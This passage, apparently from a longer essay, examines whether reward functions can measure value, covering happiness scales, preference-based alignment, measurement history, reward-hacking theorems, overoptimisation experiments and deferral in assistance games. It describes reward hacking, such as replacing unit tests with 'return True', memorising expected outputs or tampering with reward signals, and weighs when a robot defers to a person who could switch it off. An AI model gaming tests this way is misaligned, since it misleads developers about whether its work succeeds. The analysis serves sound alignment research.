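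The product rule works badly for pain. If two people can have pains of 1 and 20 or pains of 5 each, the products are 20 and 25, so minimizing the product means choosing to concentrate the pain on one person. Skyrms and Narens find no sensible rule for groups in which some people have net pleasure and others net pain. When outcomes are uncertain, the product rule must also violate one of Harsanyi's conditions, because it isn't a weighted sum.

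### Do moments add up in any order?

Most people prefer dessert after the main course, which seems to contradict the assumption that order doesn't matter. Skyrms and Narens reply on Bentham's behalf that changing the order of the courses also changes how much pleasure each one gives. The assumption is about the order of the pleasures, not the order of the events that cause them.

This reply could be used to explain away any counterexample, but we can test it without a complete hedonimeter. Suppose a person has one holiday that gets steadily better and another that gets steadily worse. During each, we ask them to match every hour with an equally pleasant hour of the other. If every hour has a match and the person still thinks the improving holiday was better, the order must matter to them apart from its effect on how pleasant the hours were.

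A defender of the hedonimeter could say that this person values a good ending as well as pleasure, or remembers the last day too vividly. Either may be true, but then the judgements about whole episodes on which the theorem bases its scale wouldn't measure pleasure alone. Skyrms and Narens also acknowledge that several other assumptions are psychologically questionable, including continuity and the ability to rank every pair of episodes.

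Adding up moments also implies that a long enough life of very faint pleasure is better than any short, ecstatic one. For example, an hour at an intensity of 1,000 is worth less than 2,000 hours at an intensity of 1. Many people will dislike this, but Skyrms and Narens accept it and think Bentham would have too, since he praised contemplative pleasures partly because people can sustain them for a long time.

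### Can we average happiness ratings?

Researchers who study happiness usually ask people how happy they are, offer answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and compare the averages of different groups. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that such answers almost never show which group is happier on average.

The usual method assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and that the answers divide it into intervals. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. Group A then seems happier. But the answers contain only an order, so we could equally assume that true happiness is the exponential of these numbers. Happiness then follows a *log-normal* distribution, whose mean is

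exp(mean + variance/2)

This gives about 3.1 for group A and 3.7 for group B, so group B now ranks as happier, although nobody has changed their answer. This is possible because group B's answers vary more. If the answers of the group that first seemed happier had varied more instead, stretching the bottom of the scale rather than the top could have reversed the ranking.

Bond and Lang conclude that the bell-curve method cannot establish the ranking unless the variances are exactly equal. They tested nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions for comparing averages without assuming how happiness is distributed. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the choice between normal and log-normal distributions determined both whether men had become happier relative to women and whether the data showed an Easterlin paradox, in which growing national wealth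 does not bring greater happiness.

A reversal that is mathematically possible may still require an implausible scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, report new experimental evidence that people's use of rating scales is only mildly non-linear. They also replicated over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers and found that the direction and statistical significance of effects usually held when they relaxed the assumption that the steps on a scale are equal. This is a good reason to reject the most sceptical reading of Bond and Lang's result.

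The relative sizes of the effects were much less robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that even modest non-linearity could substantially change the implied trade-offs. Ratings may therefore show that higher income and shorter commutes make people happier, but not how much extra income would make up for a longer commute. A policy trained on average reward depends on these trade-offs as well as on the direction of each effect.

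### Is felt quality a real quantity?

The problems with ratings may lie only in the scales people use, since pleasure and pain could have real intensities, just as objects had temperatures before there were thermometers. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, a report from the Happier Lives Institute, calls the underlying claim, that feelings themselves come in units, *phenomenal cardinality*. It treats this claim as either true or false, while three other conditions for comparing ratings can hold to a greater or lesser degree: each step on the scale represents the same change in feeling, each person uses the scale in the same way over time, and different people use it in the same way.

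There is a good case for phenomenal cardinality. The difference in pain between a paper cut and a stubbed toe seems much smaller than the difference between a stubbed toe and a kidney stone. If pains could only be ranked, neither difference could be larger than the other. We seem to notice this without considering gambles, and it was presumably true before utility theory existed.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted that temperatures could only be ranked until better thermometry gave them an interval scale. Neuroscience might likewise give pleasure such a scale. Greaves considers the possibility that happiness depends on how fast certain neurons fire or on the concentration of a hormone, either of which would have a numerical scale.

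We would still need to know how a brain measurement relates to the intensity of the feeling. Suppose three pleasures go with firing rates of 10, 20 and 40. Their intensities might be proportional to the rates, or each doubling of the rate might add the same amount of pleasure. The rates don't show which is true. How a person trades minutes of one pleasure for minutes of another could help, since if intensity is proportional to firing rate, one minute of the strongest pleasure should be worth four of the weakest.

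Greaves also discusses measuring the difference between two states of happiness by counting the distinguishable levels between them. An improvement near the top of the range might span many more levels than one near the bottom, even if people consider the two equally important. Greaves therefore doubts that a physically natural scale would match what we mean by an amount of well-being. A believer in felt quality can reply that people's opinions about importance may be wrong. If trades in time, brain measurements and ratings all converged on the same scale, the best explanation would be that they measure a real quantity. They haven't converged yet, which is a reason to improve the instruments but doesn't prove that there is nothing to measure.

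Even a perfect measure of pleasure might not capture everything that is good for a person. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the experience machine, Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a device that could give someone any experiences they liked. Many people would refuse to spend their lives in it, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. This is one of the main arguments for basing well-being on desires instead of pleasure.

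### Should AI systems satisfy preferences?

Most work on AI alignment relies on a view that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls *preferentism*. On this view, people's behaviour roughly maximises a utility function that represents their preferences, and rational agents should maximise expected utility. An AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences. The paper rejects all of these claims. It concludes that utility functions can at best approximate people's preferences, partly because some options are incomparable, and it argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment.

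Their main argument is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A preference shows only that one option ranks above another, while concepts such as honesty and health also describe what they evaluate. Suppose two annotators prefer the same comment on an essay, one because it is honest and the other because it is flattering. Their clicks are identical, but if the essay were bad, the first would prefer criticism and the second would prefer praise. A reward model trained only on the clicks may favor either honesty or flattery.

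Expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are worth satisfying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that an AI system could also satisfy people by changing what they want. A measure of satisfied preferences would not distinguish this from real help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that annotators usually follow instructions to judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting their own preferences. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that could reproduce copyrighted stories, yet many of them might also think developers shouldn't offer one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose training AI systems to meet standards for their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, with everyone affected helping to negotiate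 those standards. They still accept reward functions for limited tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort.

Preferentists can answer that their theory concerns what people would want if they were well informed and had thought carefully, not every passing wish. This deals with the allergic pie eater. They can also restrict the theory to what truly attracts a person and exclude mere habits of choosing, a distinction that *AI Wellbeing* attributes to the philosopher Chris Heathwood. This version keeps an important advantage of the theory, its respect for people's own views about how to live. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* argues that the theory captures individual autonomy better than one based on happiness.

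The best preferentist answer is that people who negotiate standards for a good assistant are expressing preferences about how AI systems should behave. Someone who would enjoy the copyrighted stories but votes to forbid them has two preferences, and the one about the rule is more considered. A preferentist can therefore accept most of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend in practice.

The view that an outcome is good if it satisfies the preferences people would have after reflection is persuasive, but it makes value harder to measure, because annotators' choices are only evidence of those preferences. The same person may also have more than one set of such preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but point out that people's values can change without any gain in information. Suppose a banker takes up the violin and gradually comes to care more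 about music than money. Neither the earlier nor the later preferences rest on a mistake, and each set could have its own exact utility function. But neither function specifies which of the two an assistant should use when deciding whether to encourage the first violin lesson.

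## Could a reward function be exact because it defines the goal?

A developer could settle cases like the banker's by defining a response's value as whatever number a certain reward function gives it. The function could then never be wrong, because its output would be correct by definition, just as the length of a metre is set by definition.

### How a stipulated standard works

A standard can be exact because it defines the unit, as the kilogram once was. In 1889 an international conference declared that a particular metal cylinder "shall henceforth be considered as the unit of mass", which made the cylinder's mass exactly one kilogram by definition. According to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, a check that ended in 1991 found that the masses of the original copies differed from the cylinder's by a median of about 25 micrograms. Under the definition, these differences counted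 as errors in the copies, even if the cylinder was the one that had changed.

On 20 May 2019 a definition based on the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, replaced the cylinder. BIPM's *Resolution 1 of the 26th CGPM (2018)* (2018) put the cylinder's mass at one kilogram, with an uncertainty of about 10 micrograms, and left its later mass for experiments to determine. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) now puts it 12 micrograms below a kilogram, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms. The metal did not change in May 2019, but its mass stopped being exact because the cylinder no longer defined the unit and had to be measured like any other object.

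Defining a unit of length decides very little, since the longer of two rods is longer whether we measure in metres or inches. Defining a reward function as the standard of value would decide far more, because it would settle every comparison between responses, much as a decree might set the length of every rod.

### Two readings of a reward

In a comment on *Reward Function Design*, a 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, the user paul_dfr distinguishes two ways to interpret a reward. On the *constitutive* reading, the reward is itself the value the system is meant to maximise. On the *evidential* reading, the reward is evidence about a value outside it, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

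Suppose a reward model gives a score of 7.3 to an answer about a drug, and a pharmacist then finds that the recommended dose would be lethal. On the constitutive reading, the answer is still worth exactly 7.3, so the pharmacist has learned something about the dose but hasn't found an error in the score. On the evidential reading, the score was badly wrong. The network and the score are the same on both readings, just as the cylinder was the same before and after it stopped defining the kilogram.

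Sutton's reward hypothesis, that we can think of any goal as maximising total reward, seems to suggest that a reward function defines the goal. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also describes users as defining a reward function to encourage "some desired behavior", so they wanted something before they chose the reward. When the goal belongs to a designer, as Bowling and colleagues allow, the hypothesis is only that some reward function ranks policies as the designer does. A function that ranks them differently misrepresents the goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this gap with one reward function for the designer's preferences over outcomes and a proxy for the system to maximise, because the true function is too complex to write down exactly.

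The evidential reading may also fit animals and people, as de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward*. In standard reinforcement learning, the learner both learns from reward and tries to maximize it. If a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, the reward raises the value the mouse expects when it next hears the sound. De Font-Reaulx compares this with vision, where light on the retina updates our estimate of an object's distance but is not itself the distance. A reward signal might likewise update an estimate of value without being the value.

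De Font-Reaulx represents this with an unknown parameter that determines the true value of each step, and treats the signal as an observation of that value. In an environment small enough to list every state, a standard learning algorithm still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average. The algorithm fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for instance if the goal is healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar.

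Byrnes objects in the comments on *Reward Function Design* that a reward function is whatever fills a certain slot in a learning algorithm, and is neither constitutive nor evidential. Byrnes adds that how people interpret code doesn't change what the code does. This is right about ordinary training, which produces the same policy under either interpretation. But the interpretation determines what counts as an error, and developers can also build the evidential interpretation into the algorithm.

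*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designed reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose someone writes rewards for a delivery robot while thinking only of roads and grass, and the function gives ice a reward of zero. If the robot takes the function as its goal, it will cross a frozen pond whenever that is the shortest route. A robot that takes the function as evidence can work out that the designer would have written the same one whether ice was safe or disastrous, because the designer never considered ice. It doesn't know what crossing the pond is worth, so it can go round. De Font-Reaulx adds that such a system would have no reason to tamper with its own reward signal, since a reward it had manufactured would be misleading evidence.

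### Winning at chess and passing tests

The constitutive reading works best when a rule can check the result. The rules of chess define checkmate as a win, and winning isn't a proxy for some further goal that the player could have missed. Tournament organisers can also decide how much a draw is worth. Suppose a player can take a certain draw or try a risky attack that wins 45% of the time and otherwise loses. If a win scores 1 and a draw ½, the attack averages 0.45 points, so the draw is better. If a win scores 3 and a draw 1, the attack averages 1.35 points, so the attack is better. Neither score for a draw is inaccurate, because a draw has no value in the tournament until the organisers choose one.

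Even so, some code has to check who won. That code is a measuring instrument, and it can fail even though the rule it applies is exact. For example, a program that gets a "win" by editing the file that stores the position of the pieces has not won at chess.

The reward for programming tasks often comes from unit tests, which are short programs that run software on chosen inputs and check the outputs. In an example from Byrnes, a system can get a high score by replacing the tests with "return True", which reports success whatever the software does. Locking the test files would prevent this, but a program could still pass by storing the expected answers. If the tests check that it can sort five particular lists, it can store the five sorted lists and return them, but it will fail on a sixth list.

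We can tell that this program doesn't work without looking at the tests, so "working" can't mean passing the tests. Passing them is evidence that the program works, and developers can strengthen that evidence, for instance by testing the program on new, randomly generated lists. They could go further and require a conclusive proof that the program meets a written specification, but the specification might still leave out something users need.

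A learned reward model is even less like chess. Developers fit it to judgements about something else, such as which of two answers is more helpful, so it can always be wrong about that. They could still declare it to be the goal once training was over, but their practice shows that they don't think of it this way. They penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point because they expect the policy to find errors in the reward model, and the model couldn't have errors if it defined the goal.

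### How physicists replaced their thermometers

If a reward function defines the goal, developers could never improve it, because a retrained one would set a new goal instead of measuring the old one better. The physicist Percy Bridgman accepted a similar consequence for length in 1927. He held that a concept means only the operations for measuring it, so that length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are strictly two different quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the main reply, which is that if quantities had no real values apart from our procedures, it would be hard to explain what scientists mean by measurement error, or why newer procedures tend to be more accurate than older ones.

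Yet scientists do choose their standards and have replaced many of them. The history of temperature shows how they can replace a standard and still measure the same thing. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, compares three thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
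| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

A change of unit can't remove these differences. On the mercury thermometer, the steps from 0 to 50 and from 50 to 100 are equal, but on the water thermometer the upper step is almost three times as large as the lower one. Nobody could settle this by checking which liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, because that would require a thermometer they already trusted.

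In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 354 °C and another, made from a different glass, read 360.5 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that this showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct. Regnault's test could reject an inconsistent type of thermometer, but it could not have chosen between two consistent types that disagreed with each other.

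Physical laws filled that gap. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature using an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁, turns some of it into work, and gives out the remaining heat Q₂ at temperature T₂:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

This definition doesn't depend on how any substance expands. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases change temperature when they flow through a narrow opening and used the results to correct the air thermometer. NYU lists corrections of less than half a degree between 0 and 300 °C. Physicists later used the air thermometer's own readings to estimate how far real gases depart from the ideal, then recalibrated the thermometer. They could repeat this with the better readings.

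Thomson's scale could count as a better measure of the same quantity because it agreed closely with the best existing instruments and tied temperature to heat and work by a law that held for every substance. Physicists still run both kinds of check. Laboratories use an agreed practical scale, ITS-90, that only approximates temperature in Thomson's sense. BIPM's *Updated Estimates of the Differences between Thermodynamic Temperature T and the ITS-90* lists the independent methods used to measure the difference, including ones based on sound, radiation and electrical noise. *2022 Update for the Differences Between Thermodynamic Temperature and ITS-90* revised the estimates of the difference after these methods improved.

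### What would tie value to other quantities?

Instruments for measuring value would include choices, ratings, stated prices, gambles, and records of how people's lives went afterwards. A few seem to agree, such as the average ratings and bids in PRISM-X. That is encouraging, but agreement is only Regnault's kind of evidence, and instruments that agree can all be wrong in the same way.

An equivalent of Thomson's law for value is much harder to identify. A difference in temperature limits how much work an engine can do, whatever anyone thinks about which body is hotter. For value, we would need some other quantity that depends in a known way on how much better one outcome is than another. Expected utility theory connects utility to break-even odds, but those odds reflect people's preferences. Its defenders also count violations as people's mistakes, whereas physicists would have to give up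 a law that heat engines kept breaking. Even if Greaves is right that we may choose a precise scale of well-being, we lack laws like those that guided Thomson's choice. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, notes that researchers have not tested the supposed distances between levels of well-being with stable, convergent and sufficiently precise measurements.

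Thermometry once looked just as bad, which is a good reason not to declare value unmeasurable. In 1776, readings from the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit even for the boiling point of water, yet temperature was a real quantity. But those thermometers were not exact, so the comparison doesn't justify calling today's reward models exact.

### Value judgements in the choice of a measure

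Until such laws are found, the people who build a measure of value have to make choices that the evidence doesn't settle. Ohnesorge calls a choice *value-laden* if the evidence doesn't force it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit has no such consequences, but choosing whether to count the carbon emissions from the goods a country makes or from the goods it consumes affects which countries get the blame. A measure of well-being could be the ratio of people's positive to negative emotions, or a weighted total of income, employment and health, and whoever sets the weights makes a moral judgement. Developers of reward models make such judgements when they choose the annotators, the instructions and the rule for combining votes. If they declared the resulting reward function exact, it would still depend on these judgements, but the declaration would hide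 them.

Many philosophers now propose settling value-laden choices by consulting the people affected. Anna Alexandrova points to an online poll in which Britain's Office for National Statistics asked citizens what mattered to them before choosing between measures of well-being. Alexandrova and Mark Fabian went further by working with a British charity whose beneficiaries helped define well-being and pick the survey questions. Others, such as Andrew Schroeder, would follow the values of the general public, so that science doesn't lose trust by serving particular groups.

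Ohnesorge objects that all these proposals assume a quantity can be measured successfully in many ways, one to suit each group's values. The history of earthquake measurement suggests otherwise. Early scales ranked an earthquake's intensity at each place by signs residents could report, up to "general panic" and "great disaster". The resulting maps showed which areas were dangerous, but nobody could tell whether the steps between levels were equal, and different signs could put the same earthquake at different levels in the same place.

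In 1935 Charles Richter replaced these signs with a formula,

magnitude = log₁₀(A/A₀)

where A is the largest swing that a seismograph records and A₀ is the swing that a standard earthquake would produce at the same distance. A swing ten times as large adds 1 to the magnitude. A later scale uses the area, slip and rigidity of the fault. It gives consistent results across regions and instruments, so it is a real success as a measurement. But it assigns one number to the whole earthquake, which is of little use to people who want to know how badly their own street will shake. Seismologists in this century had to revive the intensity scales to make progress in reducing risk. Ohnesorge concludes that scientists will often have to choose between a successful quantity and one that serves the values of the people affected.

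This one case doesn't show that consultation is pointless. Residents couldn't have voted on how energy travels through rock, but they could have insisted on keeping the intensity maps as well. The case does show a risk for reward functions. Developers may find something they can measure very consistently, such as the share of tests passed, and gradually start treating it as the value they were looking for.

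Developers can still justify a stipulation by consulting the people it affects. Those people could agree on the rate at which an assistant should trade honesty against comfort, and developers could write that rate into a reward function. The function would then be exact in the way a speed limit is. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour is exactly 50 because a council chose that number, and nobody has to measure anything to confirm it. But the town can still conclude that 50 is too fast if children keep getting hurt on that road.

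## How exact must a reward function be to be acted on?

A reward function might be worth using even if it isn't an exact measure of value, just as a speed limit can be worth obeying even if it isn't the ideal speed. How much error we can accept depends on where the errors fall and how strongly training pushes a policy towards high scores.

### Errors that do no harm

Suppose a reward function gives every response 1,000 points too many. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant is harmless, because the scores still rank the responses correctly. If we generate 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score, we keep the same one as before. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either, and nor does potential shaping. (If training also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, the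 developer has to multiply the penalty by the same number.)

The average size of a reward function's errors is a poor guide to the damage they do. Adding 1,000 points to every response's score does no harm, because it doesn't change which response scores highest, but an error of 5 points on one response in a thousand can ruin a policy if it makes that response score highest.

### When can a higher proxy never mean a lower true reward?

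Let the *proxy* be the reward function that developers train on, and the *true reward* the one they would use if they had it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two functions. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are *unhackable*. A function that gives every policy the same return is unhackable with any other, but it is useless for training, so they call it trivial.

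The main theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with all the policies whose action probabilities differ slightly from its own. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that hardly ever act at random, are considered, because those sets also contain open sets.

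The condition is so strong because policies can mix outcomes in any proportion, and a policy's return is an average. Suppose the true reward assigns 2, 4 and 8 to three responses, and the proxy assigns them 2, 4 and 5. Both rank the responses in the same order, but they can favour different policies, as discussed under scale types. Consider a policy that gives the best response with probability p and the worst otherwise. If p is between one third and two thirds, this policy is better than always giving the middle response according to the true reward, but worse according to the proxy. The disagreement disappears only if the middle response is the same fraction of the way from the worst to the best on both scales, and the same argument applies to every other policy. A proxy that is safe in this sense must therefore match the true reward on an interval scale, not just in its order.

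More proxies are safe if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values all three equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with a probability of 0.6, then gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the attic with a probability of 0.5 and the kitchen for certain, although the second policy is much better for the owner.

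Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised, but they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never move from one to the other or the loss would be tiny. In the example with three responses, a policy that always gives the middle response loses only 0.04 points compared with the mixture if p is 34%, but 1.96 points if p is 66%. The theorem rules out a guarantee that inexact rewards can be safely optimised, but estimating how much harm they do requires knowing something about their errors.

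### What selection does to errors

Suppose each response's score is its value plus an error. Both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and the same variance, and the error is unrelated to the value. If a response scores 6, how good is it on average? The value and the error have identical distributions and add up to 6, so by symmetry each averages 3. Half of any gain in score is therefore a gain in value. If the variances differ, the share is

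variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

so an error with twice the standard deviation of value leaves one fifth of the gain.

If value has a standard deviation of 1 and half the variance in the score is noise, the highest-scoring of 100 responses will have an average score of about 3.5 and an average value of about 1.8. A perfect measure would find a response worth 2.5 on average. With 10,000 responses, the value rises to 2.7, against 3.9 for a perfect measure. The selected response's score averages twice its value, but choosing from more responses still helps, and the noisy measure achieves 71% of the possible gain. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

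The result changes if very large errors are too common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes *light-tailed* errors, such as those on a bell curve, from *heavy-tailed* ones, whose chance of exceeding a level x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. It proves that if the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of value, selecting for ever higher scores brings the average value back to where it started. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average value grows without limit.

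To see how the gain disappears, suppose that value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score is exactly right for 999 responses in 1,000 and 10 points too high for the other one.

| Responses kept | Average value |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Scores above 2 | 2.27 |
| Scores above 3 | 1.89 |
| Scores above 4 | 0.13 |
| Scores above 5 | 0.00 |

Responses with a true value above 5 are so rare that nearly every score above 5 comes from the fault. The fault has only one size here, so the average value would rise again for scores above 10. With a heavy-tailed error, there are larger and larger faults, so the average would not rise again.

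Kwa and colleagues also prove that heavy tails can make the usual safeguard fail. This safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one. Suppose the starting policy's chance of getting a reward above t is 1/t². A new policy could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 to 1%, which adds at least about 10 to its average reward, with a divergence of only 0.08. It could get the same increase with a divergence of about 0.00015 by raising the chance of a reward above 1 million to 1 in 100,000. If these rewards are errors, the new policy gets a high average reward and stays very close to the starting one, but is no more useful.

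Existing reward models may not have this fault. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with an extreme score. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

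Light-tailed errors aren't enough if the error depends on value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, value follows a bell curve, and the scores are exactly right for very good and very bad responses. Middling responses get large errors that average zero. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, and selecting more strongly for high scores brings the average value back to zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of some kind explains why true quality falls in experiments with real reward models.

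### Measurements of overoptimisation

Raising a proxy score so far that true quality stops rising or falls is called *overoptimisation*. The classic experiments are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every response would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. The researchers trained smaller proxies on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score as the models moved away from their starting point. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score fitted the formula

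R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training set. On this formula, the entire gain has gone by the time d is 2.7 times its value at the peak. A penalty on divergence let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, but brought no measurable improvement in the gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation.

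In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) made the most precise recent measurements of how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The pattern held even when noise reversed a third of the labels.

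Growth of this kind is extremely slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million would raise it by 41%, and doubling it from its level at 1,000 would take a trillion comparisons. More data makes a reward model safer to optimise, but approaching exactness this way takes a very large amount of it.

The gold standard in these experiments is itself a reward model, so the experiments measure how far one model departs from another, not from what is good. Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal reasoning model trained on a flawed proxy. On 320 test questions, training turned 141 right answers wrong and only 4 wrong answers right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on a smaller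 test fell from 50% to 33%. The recorded divergence had reached only 0.007 by then, so a small divergence doesn't by itself show that a policy is safe.

Updating the proxy during training helps only temporarily. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy learned to predict the scores of a more expert model. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was considerably more robust. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares the policy to a firm that exploits its regulator's rules, and finds that frequent audits reduce the policy's proxy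 reward without increasing its gold reward.

Overoptimisation is common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested a wide range of proxies in small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They explain this geometrically. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible descriptions form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this solid. If the proxy's direction and the true one are less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy through the interior also raises the true reward. But when the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

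### Staying close to the starting model

The most common way to use an inexact reward is to limit how far training can move the policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger of an inexact reward with three responses whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy produces each of the first two responses 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature.

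If only the third response has the spurious feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response scores highest. Reward and acceptability still have a correlation of about 0.8 under the starting policy, because the third response is so rare. Training with a penalty of weight λ multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

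| Weight of the penalty (λ) | Average reward | Average acceptability | Chance of the third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

A moderate amount of training with this faulty reward is better than none, but a large amount is much worse. The developer can't tell when to stop from the rewards alone, because the average reward rises with each row of the table.

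Another way to limit training is *quantilisation*, which picks at random from, say, the top tenth of the starting policy's responses. No response can then become more than ten times as likely as it was at the start. If the starting policy causes a certain harm once in a million responses, the new one causes it at most once in 100,000, whatever errors the reward function contains. But the system also can't find an excellent response that the starting policy would almost never produce.

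*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes training a policy to do reasonably well under every reward function close to the learned one. It measures performance by regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for each reward function, rather than by reward alone.

### Uncertainty and deference to people

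A machine could also treat its estimate of the reward as uncertain and ask people when it matters. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse this as an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but can only learn about it from the person's choices. The robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then approves the plan or switches the robot off.

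Suppose a robot plans a new way of handling a shop's refunds. It estimates that the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth -10.

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Defer to an owner who is always right | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Defer to an owner who is wrong 10% of the time | 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5 |
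| Defer to an owner who is wrong 50% of the time | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 |

Deferring is best as long as the owner is wrong less than 40% of the time. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, deferring to an owner who wrongly blocks it 10% of the time is worth only 9, so the robot goes ahead. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about people's utility never does best by deferring if people sometimes make mistakes, and that an uncertain robot always does at least as well by deferring if they never do. When the robot is uncertain and people are fallible, whether deferring is best depends on how often people are wrong and what the robot believes about their utility.

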